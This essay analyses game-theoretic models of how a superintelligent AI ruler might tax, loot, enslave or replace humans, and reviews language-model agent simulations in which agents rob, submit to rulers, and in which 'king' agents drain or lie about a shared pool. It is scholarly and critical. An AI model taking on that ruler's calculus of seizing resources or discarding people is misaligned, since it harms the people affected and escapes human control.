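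In the first, a government can punish theft. The AI chooses between buying the zinc and stealing it, and people then decide whether to impose a sanction that would leave the AI worse off than if it had paid. They impose it only if the sanction costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs them 50 and punishing it costs 20, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If the theft costs them only 10, the AI expects no punishment and steals it. People who expected more thefts might punish this one at a loss to discourage the next, but Thompson's game ends after one round.

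In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of an equally strong rival. The AI can take everything now and lose future production when people leave, or it can "skim" a smaller amount each year and keep people there. If it is patient enough, it skims. Thompson calls this a market for theft, in which AIs compete by taking less. Konrad and Skaperdas's lords also compete, but they fight over peasants who cannot leave. Rivalry between AIs would therefore protect people only if they could move and the AIs did not divide the territory and close the borders.

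In the third, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. Let *S* be what it gets by looting everything now, *T* the tax it could collect every year, and *s* the smaller amount it could take each year after looting, when people have less to work with and less reason to work. With a discount factor of *δ*, a tax of *T* every year, starting now, is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). Looting is worth *S* now and *s* in every later year, so the AI prefers to tax if

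*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δ*(*S* − *s*), and rearranging this gives

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

With *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the threshold is 70/90, or about 0.78. At a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and looting 140, but at 0.7 taxing is worth 100 and looting about 123. Higher taxes reduce the threshold, to 0.56 if the ruler can collect 50 a year. A higher income after looting raises it, to 0.93 if *s* is 25.

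Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose power. Olson's rulers start to behave like roving bandits when they expect to lose power soon, and an AI that expects its developer or a rival to replace it could do the same. Even if it valued next year's zinc as highly as this year's, a 25% chance of losing its position each year would give it an effective discount factor of 0.75, which is low enough to make it loot.

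Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, since such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire by turning a powerful AI into a looter. But the warning applies only to an AI that is already strong enough to loot, and short-sightedness might keep an AI from becoming that strong.

In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson borrows the solution from Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, a study based on west central Africa in the late precolonial period. People produce only enough for themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay for it before they produce it. It will pay if *β*, the discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery, is at least *I*/*E*,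 where *E* is the value of the trade to the AI and *I* is what it gets by leaving people alone. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, *β* has to be at least 0.6. People don't need to coordinate, because anyone who produces a surplus without being paid first will lose it.

Thompson presents this as the bleakest of the four cases, but the payoffs in the model suggest otherwise, because people who are paid in advance get the full benefit of a trade, which is more than they get when the AI taxes them. If they can refuse to work in the fourth case, it is unclear why they can't refuse in the third, where Thompson gives them no choices at all. A superintelligence might also threaten to hurt anyone who produced too little. The protection that trade on credit offers therefore depends on whether the AI can force people to work, an option the model leaves out.

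### Subjects who are unproductive, replaceable or dangerous

The case for taxation assumes that subjects produce more than their upkeep, that the ruler can't cheaply replace them with machines, and that they don't threaten the ruler. The table shows what the ruler in the example does when one of these assumptions fails.

| | *δ* = 0.7 | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | Loots | Taxes | Taxes |
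| Subjects yield only 2 a year in tax, and nothing after looting | Loots | Loots | Taxes |
| Machines costing 100 would yield 35 a year | Loots | Replaces them | Replaces them |
| Taxed subjects have a 2% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler | Loots | Taxes | Loots |

In the second row, subjects produce barely more than their upkeep, and the threshold rises to 0.98. If they produced no surplus at all, even the most patient ruler would not keep them for their taxes. Olson points out that hunter-gatherers had little reason to take slaves, because captives could not produce enough above subsistence to pay for guarding them. A ruler may therefore leave people who produce no surplus in peace if they have nothing worth taking, but has a reason to seize their land if it is valuable.

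Thompson's reply relies on comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at everything, it would gain by leaving simple work to them and using its own limited capacity for tasks that only it can do. This argument shows that human labour would be worth something to the AI, but not that it would be worth more than the land and energy people need to live. If a worker produced goods worth 10 to the AI and used resources that could earn it 15 elsewhere, the AI would do better without the worker.

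In the third row, the ruler can spend the 100 it has looted on machines that yield 35 a year, starting the following year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the machines are worth 315, compared with 300 from taxing. The ruler now keeps its subjects only if its discount factor is between about 0.78 and 0.86. Below that range, it loots them and spends the proceeds. Above it, the ruler replaces them with machines. Patience protects the subjects in Thompson's model, but here a very patient ruler replaces them because it is willing to wait for the machines to pay off.

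The best reply is that the ruler may be able to have both machines and people. If there is enough land and energy for both, it can collect 35 from one and 30 from the other. The danger is greatest when the two compete for the same resources, and it grows as machines get cheaper.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, and Thompson argues that the greater the harm, the more reason they have to find a way of paying. But however strong their reason, people would find it hard to bribe an AI that needs nothing they have.

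The last row assumes that looting leaves the subjects too weak to rebel. A ruler that taxes them instead collects 30 this year, but each year it faces a 2% chance of getting nothing from then on. Taxing is then worth 30/(1 − 0.98*δ*), which exceeds the value of looting only if the discount factor is between about 0.80 and 0.99. A very patient ruler loots because even a small yearly risk will probably end its rule eventually. If the yearly risk were 10%, the ruler would loot at any discount factor.

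A ruler might avoid this by disarming its subjects and continuing to tax them. If guards who cost 5 a year removed the threat completely, the ruler would tax whenever its discount factor was at least 0.83. Disarmament works when the tools of production are different from the tools of rebellion, as ploughs are from guns. It would be harder for an AI that depended on people who could make chips and train models, since they could use the same skills to build a rival AI.

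Thompson concludes that full confiscation requires an impatient ruler, no credible sanctions and no exit. The last two rows show that it can also happen under a patient ruler, so the conditions for it are broader than Thompson suggests.

### What the ruled get from a stable ruler

When the inequality holds, the ruler has no reason to change its behaviour. The inequality has no term for the subjects' welfare, which matters only as far as it affects *T* and *s*. Thompson accepts this implication and extends the argument to slavery. A patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could take from them, and would avoid torture that reduced their output. By the same logic, it would have no reason to support people who will never produce more than they consume.

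Olson compares a stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that hunts elk. He means the comparison to show how much better off people are under a stationary bandit than under anarchy, but a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them.

People can be worse off under a dominant power than under anarchy. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, the peasants were safe from bandits but poorer than before. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, also find that output and popular welfare can be lower under a self-interested ruler than under anarchy or organised banditry. Their ruler may provide protection and other public goods, but he chooses those that raise revenue, and these can leave his subjects worse off once he has adjusted their taxes.

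Bad rule can last even when everyone except the ruler would gain by ending it. Olson notes that each rebel bears the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Azfar and McGuire find that a milder remedy also fails. In their model, an autocrat lets a province elect its own government, which can tax and spend on public goods. Even if this government cares only about its citizens, it does nothing, because the autocrat's taxes are already so high that adding to them would cost the citizens more than the new public goods were worth.

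## Language-model agents that submit to a ruler

In the models described so far, the ruler's strength is an assumption. Dai and colleagues instead started with nine nearly equal agents, all run by the language model GPT-3.5, to see whether they would submit to a ruler. They did, and robbery almost stopped. How far this supports Hobbes depends on how much of the outcome was determined by the rules of the simulation.

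### Nine agents with food and land

Each agent starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it chooses to farm, offer a trade, donate something or rob another agent of food or land. Farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Agents differ at random in aggressiveness, covetousness and strength, and each remembers the last 30 events it was involved in.

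An agent that is robbed can resist or concede. If it resists, its chance of winning depends on the difference in strength between it and the robber. If it concedes, it becomes the robber's subordinate. The superior can then take whatever it likes from the subordinate and is supposed to protect it from everyone else. Dai and colleagues call each concession a social contract, and say that a commonwealth exists once all the other agents are subordinate to one ruler, directly or through a chain of superiors.

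All four runs with the standard settings ended in a commonwealth. In the plotted run, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first, and a single ruler had emerged by day 21. The averages below cover 85 runs, most of them with some setting changed.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
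| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trade offers | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The increases in farming and trade are little evidence of any change beyond the fall in robbery. These are shares of a fixed total, so when robbery falls, something else has to rise. Farming made up 78% of the actions other than robbery before there was a ruler and 76% afterwards, so the balance between farming and trade hardly changed. The agents didn't become more trusting either, since they accepted a third of trade offers before and 30% after.

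### What the rules settled in advance

A concession is permanent, and if a superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates pass to the new superior. Each concession therefore reduces the number of independent agents by one. Nine agents need eight concessions to reach a single ruler, and they will eventually get there as long as independent agents keep robbing one another and victims sometimes concede. If one independent agent robbed another each day and the victim tossed a coin to decide whether to concede, the eight concessions would take 16 days on average, even if no agent reasoned about security.

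The rules also account for much of the peace that follows. A subordinate cannot refuse its superior's robberies, so those never count as resisted. The prompts, which describe the world to the model, bar a subordinate from acting against its superior or targeting anyone outside its own group. They also exclude a commonwealth's subordinates from the agents one can rob. Together, these instructions leave the subjects of a single ruler with nobody to rob. Some subjects must have ignored them, since a few robberies still met resistance.

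The ruler itself seems to have been restrained. It takes about 11% of the actions in a group of nine, so even if it committed all the remaining robberies, it robbed on only about one day in three. This resembles the behavior of Olson's stationary bandit, but a simpler explanation is that the agents read in their prompt that robbing subordinates brings no fame and that glory matters even more than survival.

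Superior strength had little to do with who ruled. An agent with a typical strength advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of its fights. Even the strongest of nine agents would typically have only about a 65% chance of beating the weakest. Subordinates add nothing to their superior's strength, so a ruler with seven of them has the same odds against the last independent agent as it had on the first day. The group is therefore not a dominant coalition.

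Even the initial war is partly a result of the prompt. Ten units of land yield an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent eats, although Dai and colleagues describe food as scarce at the start. In the prompt, they also tell agents that they can gain food by robbing in the beginning, that farming will not improve their social position, and that no ethical considerations restrain them.

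The resulting order resembles Hobbes's commonwealth by acquisition, in which people submit to someone who has them in his power. But Hobbes's subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, whereas these subordinates can never leave. Their superior can also protect them only by robbing the offender in turn.

Later surveys have described the result more generously. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) cites it as showing that agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience", although these agents could talk to one another only to propose trades. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) also discusses the experiment and says such systems produce cooperation and norms without hardcoding.

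### Memory and chance

Agents with longer memories came under a single ruler sooner. The correlation between memory length and the time this took was −0.38, so memory length accounts for about 15% of the variation. Agents that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average and sometimes never formed a commonwealth. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate lengthened the process from 21 to 36 days.

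The prompt again offers a more direct explanation than the one Hobbes would give, that experience of war teaches people to seek peace. It instructs a victim to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, and an agent that remembers only one day can't know that it has. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is consistent with this instruction.

The agents' behavior also depended on top-p, a sampling setting that limits a language model's choice of next word to the most probable ones. At 0.5, which makes the agents more predictable, they only robbed and resisted. Lower settings delayed or prevented the emergence of a single ruler. At settings close to 1, some answers were nonsense, such as a choice to "party" or to "inherit" land from a previous self.

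This result fits poorly with a Hobbesian reading. Dai and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the most likely answer would also be the most rational one. If that worked, the most rational agents kept fighting, and others submitted only because they sometimes gave less likely answers. One such answer is enough, because a concession can't be undone. Dai and colleagues suggest that the predictable agents might have submitted in longer runs, which the team lacked the resources to simulate.

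Most other settings made little difference. The agents' aggressiveness and covetousness were only weakly related to the outcome, and groups of 5, 9 and 15 behaved much alike. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is robust, but we would also expect it if the rules led to a single ruler whatever the agents were like.

The agents responded to experience in one way that the rules did not require, by waiting longer to rob again after a victim resisted than after a victim gave in.

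### Are the models repeating Hobbes?

GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly included *Leviathan* and many summaries of it, so its agents might be reproducing Hobbes's story from that data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a different experiment, in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and the whole population settled on a single word. They showed the instructions to 14 models, including GPT-3.5, and asked whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move, and many correctly predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer can't tell whether such agents work out a convention themselves or reproduce one from their training. They doubt that disguising the game would help, and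 recommend inventing a new one or controlling the training data.

The experimenters responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They argue that recognising the game doesn't tell a model which word will win, and that a small committed group could overturn an established word, which should not happen if the agents were following a script. But they accept that games with a well-known outcome are more exposed to data leakage. When they informally tested models on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, most models said they had based their choices on the literature.

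By that standard, *Artificial Leviathan* is highly vulnerable, because the ending of Hobbes's story is famous. Its prompts even mention glory, violent death and a commonwealth. Other simulations are more explicit about their sources. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general-purpose simulator, includes a social contract scenario that has environments based on Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau and starts with government agents already in place.

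The sampling result counts against the simplest version of the objection, though. If GPT-3.5 were reciting Hobbes, its most likely answers should have led to submission, but they led to more fighting. Recall may explain the agents' fighting better than their submission to a ruler.

Three controls would help separate the possibilities. The first keeps the rules but replaces GPT-3.5 with agents that choose at random. If a ruler emerges just as often and robbery falls just as far, the language model contributed little. The second keeps Hobbes's vocabulary but lets subordinates leave a ruler that robs them and fails to protect them. Agents that respond to incentives should leave, while agents that follow Hobbes's story should stay. The third keeps the incentives but describes them in non-political words, though Barrie and Törnberg's doubt about disguises applies here. Dai and colleagues report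 a range of parameter changes but none of these controls.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) raises an objection that would survive all three. Only parties with interests can cooperate or defect, and a language model such as GPT-3.5 has nothing at stake, even when its character loses its land.

### Learners that had never read Hobbes

The programs in Long's 2019 thesis avoid both problems. They began with no knowledge of political theory, and the rewards they received changed their later behavior.

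Four agents played the Civilization Game on a grid of 16 squares. An agent claims each square it moves onto and earns a point per turn for every square it holds. When an agent enters another agent's square, it earns 10 points and the victim loses 25. Ordinary Q-learners kept invading one another, and in a first test they scored little better than agents that moved at random.

Long then added three mechanisms taken from Hobbes. First, whenever one agent learned from a move, the others updated their own estimates as if they had been in its place. Second, the agents voted each round on whether to defer to a sovereign, and if at least three of the four agreed, all had to stay where they were and farm. Third, every agent earned a bonus if the vote passed, and those who had voted to defer lost 10 points if it failed. (The thesis gives the bonus as 10 points in one place and 15 in another.) Over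 250,000 steps, repeated three times, the modified agents learned to defer reliably and invasions fell to zero.

The fall in invasions is again partly a matter of definition, because nobody can invade after a successful vote. The agents had to learn to vote for the sovereign, even though their incentives favoured voting against. An agent that votes against still gets the bonus if the others pass the measure, and loses nothing if they don't. Voting in favour benefits an agent only when its vote decides the result. Long overcame this by having every agent learn from a successful vote as if it had voted in favour.

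The comparison also favoured the modified agents. The ordinary learners could vote, and their scores included the bonus, but Long did not let them learn from it. He tested the three mechanisms only together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

Long's sovereign is part of the game's code, so it has no interests that would lead it to plunder. He suggested that later work make it a separate agent. His design is less rigid than that of Dai and colleagues in one respect, because the agents had to renew the sovereign's authority every round and could have withdrawn it.

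### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated *Artificial Leviathan* with the models of 2025 or 2026. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), which cites that paper, describes the long-run emergence of authority as underexplored. Some recent simulations examine other ways of creating order. In Emergence World, for example, the agents of a simulated town vote and make laws (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026). Other simulations test individual parts of Hobbes's account.

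Agents also start out violent with models other than GPT-3.5 and without a prompt that recommends robbery. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gave agents no explicit instruction to survive, and the larger models still attacked at rates above 80% when resources were extremely scarce. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games of war and peace. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81% of those with more players. When the agents knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. This fits Kavka's argument about a known last round, but the argument appears in textbooks, so the models may have recalled it.

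Isolated aggressors can also be killed instead of submitting. In a case from *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an agent prompted to be selfish decided that another selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly, although its prompt contained no instruction to attack other selfish agents. A coalition of agents with moral prompts then killed the weakened victim, followed by the attacker.

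*MASS* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) comes closest to simulating the whole path from a state of nature to a ruler. Its agents start without a state and redistribute resources through conflict and cooperation. Leaders appear once a parameter for the technology of conflict reaches 0.86, compared with 0.76 in the economic theory that Liu and Xiong were testing. Spending on conflict falls from about 23% of resources to under 10%. Liu and Xiong say that this agrees with the theory, but the theory predicted 30% to 45% before a hierarchy formed. Their system also steers agents along a path chosen to suit the research question and gives them memories based on records of human behaviour, so even a closer match would be weak evidence that the agents had submitted to a ruler of their own accord.

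Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studies how an appointed ruler behaves rather than how agents choose one. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original 120 dollars, but the pool collapses if less than 12 dollars remains. In one version, all four are equal. In the others, three agents choose how much to take before the fourth does. The fourth is either a boss, who has the same 30-dollar limit as the others, or a king, who can take everything that is left.

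Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by an average of 34.5% under a boss and 72.7% under a king, compared with runs among four equals. It fell by 87.3% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. With GPT-5, the pool lasted in every run under a boss and in none under a king. GPT-4o's kings preserved it in every run unless they could lie.

Thompson's test for looting shows how much this hurt the kings themselves. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the three subjects take 15 each, a king who also takes 15 gets 20, and the pool recovers fully. A king who takes all the remaining 75 gets 25 once and empties the pool. A king therefore does better by looting only if his discount factor is below 0.2 or it is the last round. Yet GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and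 the pool lasted one round.

When Borah asked six of the models, including GPT-4o-mini, to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their behavior.

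## Keeping order without a ruler

Borah's kings often destroyed a resource that could have benefited them for many rounds, so agents have good reason to look for ways to keep agreements without giving anyone so much power. One of Hobbes's own arguments gives self-interested agents a reason to keep some agreements without a sovereign, even though he thought peace needed one.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

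In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he gains by it. They disagree only about cases in which the other party has already done its part or some power can make it do so. In those cases the Foole already has what he bargained for, and keeping his own promise can only leave him worse off. His argument is strongest when the breach would make him powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

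Hobbes replies that in a condition of war nobody can hope to survive by his own strength or wit without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant reveals that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. No group that unites for defence will accept or keep him except by mistake, and he can't sensibly stake his life on their mistakes. Some cheats prosper, but Hobbes holds that a lucky result doesn't make a choice reasonable. He argues similarly against seizing a throne by rebellion. The rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does succeed, he teaches others to do the same to him.

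This argument works only if others learn of the breach and refuse to deal with the Foole, and if he can't manage without them. An agent that could defend itself alone would have little to fear from exclusion, so the reply rests on Hobbes's premise of equality. Vanderschraaf (2007) explains in *Covenants and reputations* that Hampton and Kavka also saw a puzzle here, because if the reply succeeded completely, people would keep their covenants without a government and Hobbes wouldn't need his sovereign.

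### How patient agents have to be

We can use repeated games to work out when the loss of future cooperation outweighs the gain from cheating. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses these payoffs for two construction firms that can keep their bids high or undercut each other.

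Suppose both agents follow a strategy called grim trigger: keep the peace until the other attacks, then attack forever. With a discount factor of *δ*, lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). An agent that attacks now gets 5 today and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Peace is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, and so

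*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what an agent gains by attacking today, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff on the day it attacks and its payoff under punishment. At a discount factor of 0.6, peace is worth 7.5 and attacking is worth 6.5. At 0.4, peace is worth 5 and attacking is worth about 5.7.

Grim trigger is fragile because it makes punishment permanent, even for a mistake. If each agent attacks by mistake in 1% of rounds, peace lasts only about 50 rounds on average. A shorter punishment lets peace resume after a mistake, but it deters attacks only if agents are more patient. If the punishment is one round of mutual attack, a cheat gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so an agent that discounts the future at all still benefits from cheating. Two rounds of punishment are enough if *δ* is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54.

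As in Kavka's version of the game, peace is only one of many equilibria. If the agents are patient enough, there is another in which one agent attacks every second round and the other tolerates it. The attacker averages 4 and the other agent 1.5, and the other agent tolerates the attacks because both still do better than under permanent war. More generally, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible average payoffs that are better for both than those in an equilibrium of the single-round game, a result called the folk theorem.

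### When one agent is stronger

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that punishment reduces a cheat's payoff to 1. But a strong agent may lose much less in a war with a weak one. If the weak agent can reduce the strong agent's payoff only to 2, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. If it can reduce that payoff only to 3, the threshold rises to 1, and no discount factor is high enough.

| Strong agent's payoff under punishment | Discount factor needed for peace |
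|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | None is high enough |

In the last row, the strong agent gets 5 once and then at least as much as peace would have given it. Making it more patient doesn't help, because it has nothing to lose later. This is the central limit on mutual restraint between unequals. In 1751 the philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion about imaginary creatures that are rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us in dealing with them.

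The weak agent must also be willing to carry out its threat. Between equals, a victim gets 1 if it fights back and 0 if it submits. If the victim got −1 for fighting a much stronger agent, it would do better to submit, and the strong agent would have no reason to believe the threat.

In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger folk theorem that allows harsher punishments than a return to mutual attack. Even these can't push an agent below the payoff it can secure when all the others try to minimize it. That payoff depends on how many others punish the agent. One weak agent may be able to reduce a strong one's payoff only to 3, but if several together can reduce it to 1.5, the threshold is about 0.57. Weak agents that want a strong one to show restraint therefore need to punish it as a group.

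### Reputation and exclusion

A group can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it. In Vanderschraaf's model, members of a community meet changing partners and can keep their side of a covenant, cheat, or boycott the other party. An agent gets 1 if both keep the covenant, 1 + *g* if it cheats a partner who keeps it, and 0 if either boycotts. If everyone boycotts a cheat forever, an agent does at least as well by keeping the covenant as by cheating when the discount factor is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 0.5 if *g* is 1.

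The option to boycott also makes offences easier to identify. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish only by attacking, so an onlooker may mistake the punishment for a new offence. In Vanderschraaf's game, punishers refuse to interact with the offender instead, so any agent who cheats is an offender.

Vanderschraaf's proofs require common knowledge of who has cheated, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When he simulated a community whose members could communicate only in private, reputation failed to deter cheats. Hobbes's warning to the Foole therefore depends on something like a public record. Vanderschraaf (2010) later considered an "Invisible Foole", who cheats without damaging his reputation. Others can't shun someone they can't identify, but they may all stop cooperating if they notice enough injustices. The cheat would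 then suffer too.

Newcomers are also a problem because they have no record. Leeson, whose work on trade with bandits came up earlier, also studied how strangers in precolonial Africa traded without a common government. He argued that newcomers first made investments that would pay off only over many trades, such as adopting their hosts' customs or religion. Suppose such an investment costs 10, honest trade pays 3 per round, and a cheat gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. The cheat loses 5 overall, while an honest trader with a discount factor of 0.9 earns a discounted total of 30, for a net gain of 20. Cheats therefore have no reason to join, even if nobody can recognise them.

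### A public standard of wrongdoing

A boycott can also fail because agents disagree about what counts as cheating. One buyer may think a delivery is unacceptably late while another thinks it is fine. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) study this problem in *What is Law?* with a model of one seller and two buyers who pay in advance and can't force the seller to deliver.

Suppose the price is 100, delivery costs the seller 55, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. The seller saves 55 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer stays away for the next period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, so cheating is still profitable. It stops being profitable if both buyers stay away, because the lost profit is then worth 81 today. Each buyer therefore needs the other's help to deter the seller from cheating.

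In the model, the wronged buyer, A, starts a boycott and names the standard the seller violated, such as the rules of a merchants' guild or the customs of a village as its elders state them. The other buyer, B, then decides whether to join. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to a buyer and the seller has an opportunity to cheat each buyer in 20% of periods. Without deterrence, B expects to gain 0.8 × 150 − 100 = 20 per period. With full deterrence, it gains 50. Joining the boycott costs B its expected 20 for one period and brings it an extra 30 in every later one, so joining is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.4.

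B can't get this protection without helping A. If B ignored a wrong done to A, A would conclude that the standard no longer suited B and would stop boycotting as well. B punishes the seller to keep the arrangement going, whether or not B cares about A.

The standard only has to partly match each buyer's own idea of a wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, B gains by joining the boycott if the standard covers more than about 7% of what B regards as wrongs. If A thinks B has a 50% chance of joining, A needs the standard to cover about 31%, because A has to boycott for two periods and is alone in the first. A can't start a boycott under a standard that ignores B's interests, because B would have no reason to join.

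Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain several features that people associate with the rule of law. The standard has to be public, clear and stable, and it must protect everyone whose help the group needs to punish wrongdoers. An institution has to settle disputed cases, but it doesn't need the power to enforce its rulings.

That protection may not extend to anyone else. If a third buyer enters the market and two are still enough for an effective boycott, the standard can leave the third unprotected. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of rules that protect two members of an elite but not a peasant. Decentralised punishment can therefore support an unequal order, in which agents who aren't needed for enforcement have no protection.

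### Who bears the cost of punishing

In the two-buyer model, neither buyer can leave the punishing to the other, because a boycott by one has no effect. Larger groups face a free-rider problem. Suppose ten agents each gain 4 from deterrence, deterrence requires five punishers, and each punisher loses 1 by punishing. If six agents punish, any one of them can stop and avoid that loss without ending deterrence. If exactly five punish, each has reason to continue, since stopping would avoid a loss of 1 but give up a gain of 4. If nobody punishes, no agent gains by starting alone. The group can therefore settle at five punishers or at none.

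A 2010 evolutionary model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, which Hadfield and Weingast discuss, produces a similar result. Punishers in the model signal that they are willing to act, then punish only if enough others are ready. In the stable state, groups tend to have just enough punishers to make punishment worthwhile.

Another remedy is to punish agents who fail to punish. Under Vanderschraaf's strictest rule, agents shun both known cheats and anyone who deals with them. But then somebody has to punish those who ignore this rule, and so on without end. Hadfield and Weingast exclude such strategies from their model, partly because it is hard to find a reason to follow them except that everyone else does.

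Members of some historical groups could punish cheats at little cost, or even at a profit. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who relied on agents in distant Mediterranean ports to sell their goods. In his account, published in 1989 and 1993, members of the group refused to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. Refusing was also in each merchant's own interest, because an agent whom nobody else would hire had no future jobs to lose and so needed higher pay to stay honest.

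In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine. On some irrigation canals in Spain, farmers take turns, so the next in line has a reason to watch whoever is using the water. Penalties in the lasting systems usually start small and rise with repeated offences, so a single mistake doesn't end cooperation as it does under grim trigger.

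### How far the historical cases reach

Sceptics reply that such cases involve small groups, members of similar power, or a state in the background. Törbel had about 600 inhabitants, and the known Maghribi traders numbered in the hundreds. Ostrom herself thought that lasting arrangements generally need a government that lets users make their own rules. In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the Maghribi traders also used courts to enforce their contracts, although Greif rejected their reading of the evidence.

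Leeson's cases are the best answer to the objections about size and the state, because his traders came from different peoples and had no common government. The objection about power is harder to answer. Hadfield and Weingast cite a 1993 survey in which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that small egalitarian communities used ridicule, disobedience and, as a last resort, assassination to restrain people who tried to dominate them. This supports Hobbes's claim that a confederacy of the weak can endanger the strongest, but such restraint works only where the weak can still hurt the strong. The African producers in Leeson's study of bandits, for example, couldn't punish their raiders.

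### Reputation among language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems) (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested reputation among twenty agents run by GPT-4o mini. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts described half the agents as rational and self-interested and the other half as altruistic.

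After each encounter, an agent wrote short assessments of its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1. It then decided whether to keep the partner as a contact for future rounds. It could also gossip about the partner to another agent, which decided how much to believe it based partly on the gossiper's reputation. Ren and colleagues ran two more scenarios, one about joining an energy-saving programme and one about investments in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives average cooperation in the last five rounds.

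| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Without reputation or gossip, only 9% of choices in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative. Half the agents were altruistic, so most of them must have stopped cooperating. With both reputation and gossip, the self-interested half must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, if the two halves played equally often. Reputation and gossip also made a large difference with two other models, raising cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

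Gossip added only a few percentage points, perhaps because agents in a group of twenty can judge most of the others from experience. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, whereas Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on negative gossip spreading. Agents did drop contacts with poor reputations, and cooperative agents formed dense clusters.

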